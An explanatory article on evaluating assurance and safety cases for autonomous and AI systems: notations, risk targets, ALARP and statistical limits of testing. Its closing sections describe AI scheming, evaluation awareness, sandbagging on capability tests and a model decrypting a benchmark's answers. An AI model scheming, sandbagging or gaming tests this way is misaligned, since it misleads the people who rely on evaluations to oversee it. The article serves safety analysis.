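# How assurance cases are evaluated for autonomous and AI systems

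## What an assurance case is and what its evaluator has to decide

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. Organisations that run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to justify operating them to a regulator or their own board. AI developers began publishing safety cases too in 2025. The evaluator has to decide whether to accept the case, which is always a judgement because no assurance case amounts to a proof.

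### The parts of a case

One common definition comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. It defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do what it should in a particular use and environment.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives the example that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The top-level claim is the conclusion the whole case is meant to establish. It is usually too broad to test, so the author breaks it into sub-claims, and those into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to check directly against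 evidence, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Context specifies what the claim covers, such as the system version, site and weather. An autonomous system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which the author claims it is safe. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on but does not support.

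The international standard on systems assurance, quoted in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), calls for an argument that is "sound" in the logician's sense, meaning that its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. Nobody can be certain that an argument is sound, because engineers never know everything about the environment and, as *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out, cannot test every path through even a moderately large program. Most authors therefore settle for an inductive argument, whose premises give strong grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

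### One small case in two notations

Suppose a refinery wants to inspect its storage tanks with a small drone and has to show that the drone will not fly over the public road. The top-level claim is that the drone stays inside the fenced area during inspection flights. The context is the site plan, the drone's model and software version, and a wind limit of ten metres per second.

The engineers have drawn a software boundary ten metres inside the fence, and their argument covers two situations. While the flight computer works, they rely on two sub-claims, that the drone's estimate of its own position is never more than three metres out and that the drone stops within five metres on reaching the software boundary. At worst, it is three metres past the boundary when it starts to brake and eight metres past when it halts, which leaves two metres to the fence. If the flight computer fails, a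 separate unit cuts the motors, and the remaining sub-claim is that the drone then comes down inside the fence. The evidence is a comparison of logged positions with a ground survey, a set of braking trials and a set of cut-off tests. The engineers also assume that the drone receives a satellite positioning signal throughout the flight.

Authors can write all this as prose, but most now draw it as a diagram. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) names two notations as the most popular: Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that GSN is more widely used. The drone case looks like this in each notation.

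| Content of the drone case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the fenced area during inspection flights | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Consider a working flight computer, then a failed one | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| The drone stops within five metres of reaching the software boundary | Sub-claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Braking trial report | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
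| Site plan, drone version, wind limit | Text in the claim, or an "other" node | Context |
| A satellite signal reaches the drone throughout the flight | A claim with no support, which counts as an assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) |
| Reason for thinking that the two situations cover every flight | Side-claim | Justification (oval marked J) |

In GSN, arrows run down from a goal to whatever supports it, with solid heads for support and hollow heads for context. In CAE, they run up from the support to the claim. GSN also requires a goal to be a full sentence and a solution to be a noun phrase, because a report is not itself a claim. No chain of arrows may lead from a goal back to itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the box they are attached to, so the wind limit on the top-level claim also applies to the braking trials.

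More fundamentally, CAE focuses on justifying each step, while GSN shows the argument's overall structure. CAE's side-claims, which state why a set of sub-claims is enough, help expose a gap in the drone case. To fill in that last row, the engineers must assert that the flight computer is always either working or failed in a way the cut-off unit detects. A computer that keeps running but steers wrongly is neither, and the case as drawn does not cover it.

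GSN would let the engineers leave that row blank, because both the strategy and the justification are optional. Rushby objects that different readers will then fill the gap with different reasoning, and he considers CAE stricter. But Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* also calls the argument element optional where the approach is straightforward, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits side-claims from its own diagrams for brevity. A diagram in either notation can therefore look complete while missing part of its reasoning. According to the SCSC standard, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

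### Where the method came from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then required every plant to hold a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions demands an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the practice a general rationale, arguing that those who create a risk should control it and that regulations should set goals and leave the means open. Explosions and leaks at the Flixborough (1974) and Seveso (1976) chemical plants led to similar duties for the chemical industry. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended extending safety cases to offshore oil. Rail, defence and aviation also adopted the method.

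According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to say how much of that fall safety cases caused, because the inquiry changed much else at the same time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

The early cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers considered an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown depended on computers. They found no good way to fit software into such a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument. Even then, the argument was often buried in the prose. Researchers at York who studied industrial cases in 1995 reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the reasoning. GSN, which York had begun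 to develop in the early 1990s, makes the reasoning explicit.

Civil aviation's software guidelines, DO-178C, instead list 71 objectives, which include reviews, tests and documents that the developer must produce. All 71 apply to software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. DO-178C specifies the evidence but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. In an assurance case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to justify the choice.

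The checklist has a strong record. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for it. His largest worry about assurance cases is that a one-off case may have only a handful of readers, whereas a whole industry has scrutinised the checklist. The weakness of a checklist is that it is based on experience with earlier systems. The refinery's engineers could review every line of code, test every written requirement, complete the checklist, and still lose the drone over the road because nobody had written a requirement about gusts.

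### Four separate decisions

An evaluator who accepts the drone case has decided four things, and each calls for different knowledge.

An evaluator has to decide whether the claimed level of safety is acceptable. "Stays inside the fence" might mean on every flight, or on all but one flight in ten thousand, and which of these is enough depends on whether a meadow or a school lies on the far side. Flight data cannot settle which is enough. Rushby (2017) notes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that regulators, insurers and other interested parties set the threshold, and that they consider public dread as well as measured danger. British nuclear inspectors ask whether the operator has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so their judgement takes cost into account.

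Whether the argument supports the claim is closer to a question of logic, and an evaluator can consider it before reading any test reports. Even if all the sub-claims are true, the drone might not stay inside, because its computer could be running but steering wrongly. A specific reason for doubt like this is called a defeater, and looking for defeaters is a large part of a reviewer's work. Rushby would like every step from sub-claims to claim to be strictly deductive, like the sum that left two metres to spare. The only uncertainty would then be whether the evidence supports the narrowest claims. He calls the proposal radical and does not know whether it is feasible. Its appeal is that a reviewer would have a definite test for each step, whereas with an inductive argument they can only judge how persuaded they are.

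The evaluator also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Two hundred braking trials on calm days are poor support for a claim that covers winds of ten metres per second, however sound the rest of the reasoning is. The evidence needs to be stronger when criticality is higher, meaning that a failure could do more harm. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the quality of evidence to match the size of the risk and the complexity of the system, and advises that an important claim usually needs several kinds of evidence.

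The last question is who has the authority to accept the case. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker acts on it, though one body sometimes fills the last two roles. An independent assessor is a reviewer from outside the development team who examines the case and reports on it. The assessor may be the best judge of the drone's braking distance but have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of the people who use the road. Wilkinson, who managed offshore safety regulation in Australia, thinks the method fails without a competent, independent regulator with legal powers, because operators prepare a case more rigorously when they expect a challenge.

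A case can pass on some of these four questions and fail on others. For example, a flawless argument with excellent evidence may establish a claim that is far too weak, or a well-chosen claim may be supported by only a handful of trials. If an evaluator reports only that the case is "convincing", readers can't tell which of the questions the evaluator answered.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

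Product evidence is about the system itself, such as the drone's logged positions, its braking distances, or a mathematical proof that the turn-back routine always ends in a stop. Process evidence is about how people specified, built and checked the system, such as records that a second engineer reviewed the code or that the designers had the right training. Process evidence supports claims about the drone only indirectly, because careful teams tend to make fewer mistakes.

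A stock GSN example shows how the two can differ. Its top-level claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. One branch uses product evidence to support the claim that each hazard is rare enough, for instance that one hazard occurs less than once in a million years. The other uses process evidence that the software met a certain "safety integrity level", a grade of development rigour. Rushby noticed that the rarity of the hazard already depends on how often the software fails, so the branches are not separate. In his redrawn version, the development grade becomes an assumption inside the hazard calculation, and the author has to explain how a grade of rigour translates into a failure rate, an awkward question that the original layout let the author avoid.

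British nuclear practice uses both kinds of evidence. In the scheme Stroud describes, one leg of the justification assesses the manufacturer's development work against the relevant standards, and another consists of tests and analyses by people independent of the manufacturer. No technique may count towards both legs. The reasoning is that doubt remains even after an adequate development process, and only independent examination of the product can reduce that doubt.

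### Safety and confidence in safety

The level of safety claimed for a system is separate from confidence, which is how strongly the evidence justifies believing the claim. An engineer might be almost sure that the drone strays on fewer than one flight in a hundred, but only fairly sure that the same drone strays on fewer than one in a thousand.

Rushby gives the relation a simple form. A system with no faults cannot fail, so the chance of failure each time someone calls on it is

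P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × (1 − P(no faults)).

The last probability is a degree of belief, which assurance aims to raise. Early nuclear regulators gave no credit for it. They presumed that a protection system was faulty and required enough testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system was free of faults, they could have reached the same overall figure with tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Those tests are much cheaper, but relying on them is justified only if there are good grounds for the 90% confidence.

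Hawkins and colleagues, whose proposal Rushby discusses, found that engineers who mix safety and confidence in one argument include every item that might bear on either, and produce "voluminous, rambling" documents. They recommend one argument about the hazards and a separate one about how far to trust the first.

A safety case can also declare an unsafe system safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, was lost with 14 people aboard after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. His *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) lists fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no alarm, and pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage. The Ministry of Defence had contracted out the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005, and he told the Piper 25 conference that this produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed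 obvious risks. Wilkinson reports the opposite problem, well-run installations with poor safety cases that didn't reflect how well they were run.

### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best of its time. Current ones write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Interest in safety cases for these models grew from 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and publication began in 2025. Google DeepMind published an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, and outside reviewers examined it. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are its own assessments of the catastrophic risk its models pose, and the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed them. The drone's engineers could write their context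 on one line, with a site plan and a wind limit. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case for a frontier model, the context is access for anyone with a free online account.

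## What level of risk the case must claim

Evidence can be sufficient only for a particular claim. Suppose a fleet of small uncrewed aircraft has crashed ten times in 100,000 flight hours. That record strongly supports a claim of fewer than one crash in 5,000 hours, but it refutes a claim of fewer than one in a million. Someone therefore has to set the acceptable risk before a reviewer can judge whether the evidence is enough. This should preferably happen before the evidence comes in, because otherwise the author can weaken the claim to fit it. Limits differ between industries, but the need to be clear about them is "invariable", according to *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), a public guide by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

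Regulators set the risk limit in several ways, which can all be tested on one invented example. A company inspects a gas pipeline across thinly populated moorland with a piloted light aircraft, flying 5,000 hours a year, and wants to use an uncrewed aircraft instead. The uncrewed aircraft crashes ten times as often but has nobody aboard, whereas one in five crashes of the piloted aircraft kills the pilot. For either aircraft, one crash in 1,000 kills someone on the ground, and one in 100,000 kills two or more people there.

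| Invented rates per flight hour | Piloted aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths aboard | 2 in a million | None |
| Deaths on the ground | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| All deaths | About 2 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

### A numerical target

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), American guidance for makers of airliners and other transport aeroplanes, says that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The limit is looser for milder failures, at about one in ten million per flight hour for a "hazardous" one, which might kill or seriously injure a few people.

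The derivation is rougher than the figure suggests. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

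10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA does not accept the number by itself. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Whether the moorland aircraft meets this target depends on the definition of "catastrophic". If only deaths count, it barely meets the target. It crashes once per 10,000 flight hours, and one crash in 100,000 kills two or more people, which gives one such crash per billion flight hours.

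But the FAA also classes as catastrophic any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing. In an airliner, the two definitions cover much the same failures. On the moor, the second definition covers every crash, and the aircraft then misses the target by a factor of 1,000 even if the crashes are divided equally among a hundred different failure conditions.

The FAA did not write its guidance for this aircraft, and the one-in-a-billion figure applies best where a failure would have consequences similar to an airliner's. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

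### As low as reasonably practicable

British law usually requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about an unsecured mine road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if these sacrifices are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. For military equipment, the Ministry of Defence (2013) also counts lost capability as a sacrifice.

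HSE has no formula for deciding when the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It accepts a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk rises, and it gives more weight to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. An operator cannot justify leaving out a precaution by saying it can't afford it. Inspectors usually compare the operator's precautions with established good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits, but a novel system may have no established practice to compare with.

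On the moor, the uncrewed aircraft would kill someone about once in 2,000 years. Suppose that parachutes would prevent nine-tenths of those deaths and cost £40,000 a year. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £900 a year, and the cost is 44 times as large. Most inspectors would probably let the company leave the parachutes out. But if a detour around two farmhouses would halve the risk for £600 a year, the company has to take it, even though the benefit is only £500 a year. The company may then fly the aircraft on the new route.

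ALARP usually applies between an upper and a lower limit on risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable one, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the boundaries for British nuclear plants as a risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year. Without an upper limit, an operator could justify a very dangerous activity because every precaution was expensive.

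### A risk matrix and a signature

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of severity along one side and bands of probability along the other. The assessor places each hazard in a cell, which gives it a rating such as "medium" or "high". In defence, the rating determines how senior the official who accepts the risk by name must be. This suits decisions that depend on the benefit, since the official can accept a risk for an urgent search that they would refuse for a publicity flight.

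The rating depends heavily on how the assessor counts. A probability of one in ten million per flight hour of a death on the moor becomes one in a hundred over a twenty-year programme of 100,000 hours, which may fall several bands higher. An assessor can also divide "crash kills a walker" into ten causes, each a tenth as likely, and move each down a band without making anyone safer. The official needs to know the units and the total risk before signing.

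### Equivalence to a piloted aircraft

The last criterion is that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. European transport regulators use a version known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must not pose more risk than the existing state of the art.

Measured by total deaths, the uncrewed aircraft is about twenty times safer than the piloted one, but it is ten times more dangerous for a farmer living under the route. The company can therefore claim equivalence only if it may offset the farmer's added risk against the pilot's gain in safety. The farmer might reasonably object that the pilot was paid to take the risk. HSE allows some offsetting of this kind. When a precaution moves the same hazard from workers to the public, inspectors offset the added public risk against the benefit.

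Equivalence also allows the new system to be as unsafe as the old one. If the piloted flights were needlessly dangerous, matching their level of risk proves little, and ALARP would still require the detour.

### Ratings for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't specify how likely or severe any harm would be. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is only one part of the risk, which also depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves.

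Other developers' documents use ratings. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, have described catastrophic risk as "very low" and later as "low". Neither phrase by itself specifies a probability, a time period, a minimum size of harm, or whether the rating covers one model or all of a company's models together. For an event that would kill 10,000 people, a reader who takes "very low" to mean one in a million would expect 0.01 deaths, while a reader who takes it to mean one in a thousand would expect ten.

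Describing a level of risk in words can work if someone defines the words. The FAA uses "extremely remote" for a failure that may occur a few times in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type, and assigns the term a range of probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, lets developers express a risk estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate".

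The harm needs a threshold as well. Google DeepMind's inability case concludes that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its operators do not share, could not lead to "severe harm". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes that term as undefined, and the case's outside reviewers had to assume a threshold of $1 billion. If a reviewer found a way for the model to cause $50 million of damage, nobody could say without a threshold whether the finding defeated the claim.

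*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that does define severe harm, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The assessment still criticises the developer for attaching no probabilities to its risk tolerances, so a reader can't tell how much chance of such harm the developer would accept.

Some developers instead claim that a model adds little risk compared with a baseline, which is a form of equivalence. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline is always the previous model, small increases in risk can compound into a large one that a fixed baseline would reveal. For example, if each of ten successive models is 20% riskier than the one before, the last is about six times as risky as the original baseline.

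### A worked case with a target of 1 in 10,000

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a trial safety case with a numerical risk claim. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories, and it wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

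The case then allots half of the allowance to harm from human malice and half to everything else. It splits the second half equally between the agent's mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's own systems. The draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code route and no number to the other, so the two together could exceed the limit for scheming. According to the draft, the allocations at this level have not yet been set.

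They also list a more basic defeater against their own claim, that the target has "no derivation" and no assessment of confidence. Anyone who doubts the aviation figure can dispute its assumption of a hundred failure conditions, but RobotCorp's figure comes with no such assumption. A derivation might start from the number of companies that will make the same claim. If a thousand did so every quarter and each only just met the target, unacceptable harm would occur about once every two and a half years. RobotCorp's managers should not be the only people who decide whether that is tolerable.

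The case is a draft, written to help decide whether to fund further safety work, and evidence for its new controls had not been gathered. But because it gives numbers, a reader can already find the gap in the allocations, which would have been hidden if each branch had claimed only that the risk was "low".

### Whether to demand a number for AI

The best reason not to state the risk as a number is that nobody has the failure rates to support one. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail. That is harder for frontier AI systems, which have general abilities, work in open-ended settings and have opaque decision logic. Ziosi and colleagues add that there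 is no relevant historical record for loss of control over an AI system. If a case gives an expert's guess of 1 in 10,000, a board might trust it as much as a measured rate, which could be worse than being told that the risk is unknown.

That is a serious objection to estimates but a much weaker one to targets. A target is the amount of risk people are willing to bear, which they can decide without failure data. If the developer then cannot show that its model meets the target, the case has not established its claim, and the decision-maker ought to know that. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the guesswork either, because rating a risk "low" still requires some judgement of probability.

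A risk estimate can be a range rather than a single figure. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces the steps from a system's abilities to a harm, then gives a range of risk with the assumptions and uncertainties written out, so reviewers can challenge each assumption. Some harms, such as discrimination, may be hard to quantify even this way, and for them a limit carefully defined in words is probably better.

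The argument for a numerical target seems stronger for deaths and large financial losses, provided that the developer reports the full range of its risk estimate. An estimate ranging from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 does not meet a target of 1 in 10,000, even though its lower end does.

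## How much testing and operating experience can prove

The most direct way to support a numerical target is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works for moderate targets, but very strict ones require more runs than anyone could carry out, even if the system never fails. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

### What a clean record supports

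Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance that all n trials succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small.

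If the refinery's drone completes 300 inspection flights without leaving the fenced area, its engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it strays on fewer than one flight in 100. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, they need 30,000 flights without a failure. If the drone strays once in n flights, the upper limit on its failure rate at the same confidence is about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 flights in total, with no second failure.

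If a failure can happen at any moment, n is measured in hours instead. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one failure per billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

The assessor must also decide what counts as one trial. RobotCorp's draft case claims a probability of harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months of use, so each trial is a three-month deployment. Establishing the claim would take 30,000 such deployments without harm, or 7,500 years of use, not 30,000 successful coding tasks. The claim also covers harm over the robots' lifetime, so the company would not know the result of even the first trial for years.

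### Two results from 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid this arithmetic for software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Just waiting for the first failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

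The two NASA researchers then considered reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as engineers remove bugs and extrapolate the curve to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

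Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They gave this exception little weight because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second. It matters more for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act. It also matters more for a language model, which can work through thousands of test prompts in parallel, so running enough trials is often the easy part of testing.

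Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a clean record predicts the future. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first require observing a billion failure-free hours.

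They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

A good record on earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should give the next one an 11/12 chance of being adequate. That leaves about an 8% chance that it is inadequate, even on the generous assumption that all the projects are alike.

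Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might achieve an extremely low failure rate but would not know it until the product had been used extensively. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not accept claims that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Aviation's software guidelines set no numerical limit on software errors and rely on development standards instead.

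Neither paper justifies giving up measurement where it is feasible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. If they only follow a standard in such a case, they may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Adding evidence from before the test

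It is unrealistic to assume an observer with no prior opinion, since engineers usually know a good deal about a system before they run it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results, but the prior belief can determine the conclusion almost entirely by itself. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed it before the tests.

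Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no dangerous fault". They then use the detailed beliefs that are consistent with that statement and give the most pessimistic prediction.

Suppose the drone's engineers can defend that 90%, and the drone has flown 10,000 hours without straying. The remaining 10% covers a faulty drone with an unknown failure rate. If it failed often, it would probably have failed already, and if it failed extremely rarely, it would probably survive the next 10,000 hours too. The worst case lies between, at about one failure per 14,000 hours. A drone with that fault has a 48.7% chance of surviving the first 10,000 hours and a 23.7% chance of surviving 20,000. The probability that the next 10,000 hours are clean is therefore at least

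(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974.

The same calculation for shorter and longer periods gives these results.

| Further operation after 10,000 clean hours | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Worst case, if 90% sure beforehand of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 91% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 97% |
| 100,000 hours | 9% | 93% |

The gain depends heavily on the 90%. If the engineers can defend only 50%, the worst case for the next 10,000 hours falls from 97% to 83%. They need proofs, code reviews and other evidence to justify the figure, and an assurance case is one way to organise that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a method for estimating confidence in a case's top-level claim in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), and suggest combining such estimates with failure-free testing or early deployment to get a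 worst-case figure for long-term reliability.

*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative inference to autonomous vehicles. The paper found that this method lets assessors use prior knowledge without becoming dangerously optimistic, though some targets remain too high to verify in practice.

The drone calculation also assumes a reasonable chance that the software has no dangerous faults, which is hard to believe of a learned component such as an image classifier. Engineers could instead claim 90% confidence that the component's failure rate is below some small figure. But the calculation would then no longer give assurance over long periods, because even a small failure rate eventually produces a failure.

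### Waymo's record

Road crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

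The benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own study with a different threshold, crashes serious enough to report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such driverless crashes in about 50 million miles.

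With about 180 injury crashes, chance alone could shift the measured rate by only about 15% either way. There is much less data on worse harms. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. That is strong evidence of an improvement, but with only three crashes the true rate could be almost three times the measured one.

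Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes over the same distance, the 3/n rule would support only a claim that its fatal crash rate is below one per 90 million miles.

Software updates make the record harder to use. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them up would leave too few crashes to compare, so the published rate is an average over many software versions. If a new release made serious crashes ten times as likely, Waymo should still expect only about one in the release's first ten million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. To show that its cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on the safety framework and safety case it applies before each release, and does not treat the comparison as proof.

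The figures also cover only the roads where the cars have driven. They exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

### When the trials are not alike

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent, represent real use, and test the same system that will enter service. Learned components and language models make all three assumptions harder to justify.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. Each frame is almost a copy of the one before, so a detector that finds the pedestrian in every frame has not passed 30,000 independent trials. If the frames come from 20 encounters with pedestrians, the upper limit on the rate of missed pedestrians is about one in seven, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent trials would support. Language-model tests have the same weakness if someone writes 30,000 prompts by filling in 50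 templates.

Failures can also be linked across systems. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program, hoping one version would work when another failed. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every team. A developer who uses one language model to catch another's mistakes should be equally wary of multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

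Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A detector trained and tested in Phoenix, for example, may do badly in a snowstorm. Some users of a language model also look for inputs that make it fail. If one prompt in a billion gets past its safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss that prompt, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Adelard considers evidence from trials and experience unlikely to be enough by itself for autonomous systems, especially once security threats are taken into account.

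The assumption that the system is unchanged fails most obviously when developers retrain a model. An engineer who repairs one isolated module of ordinary software can argue that the rest still works as before. Developers can rarely make that argument after retraining a neural network, because retraining can alter parameters throughout it. Old test results may also no longer apply after a developer changes a language model's instructions or gives it new tools.

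### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can make test results unreliable because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. The model may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its capabilities. Sandbagging is especially serious for an inability argument, which relies on low scores as evidence of safety.

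A model that recognises a test can also score higher as a result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers. An inflated score barely weakens an inability argument, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. It would mislead someone relying on the model to do the task well.

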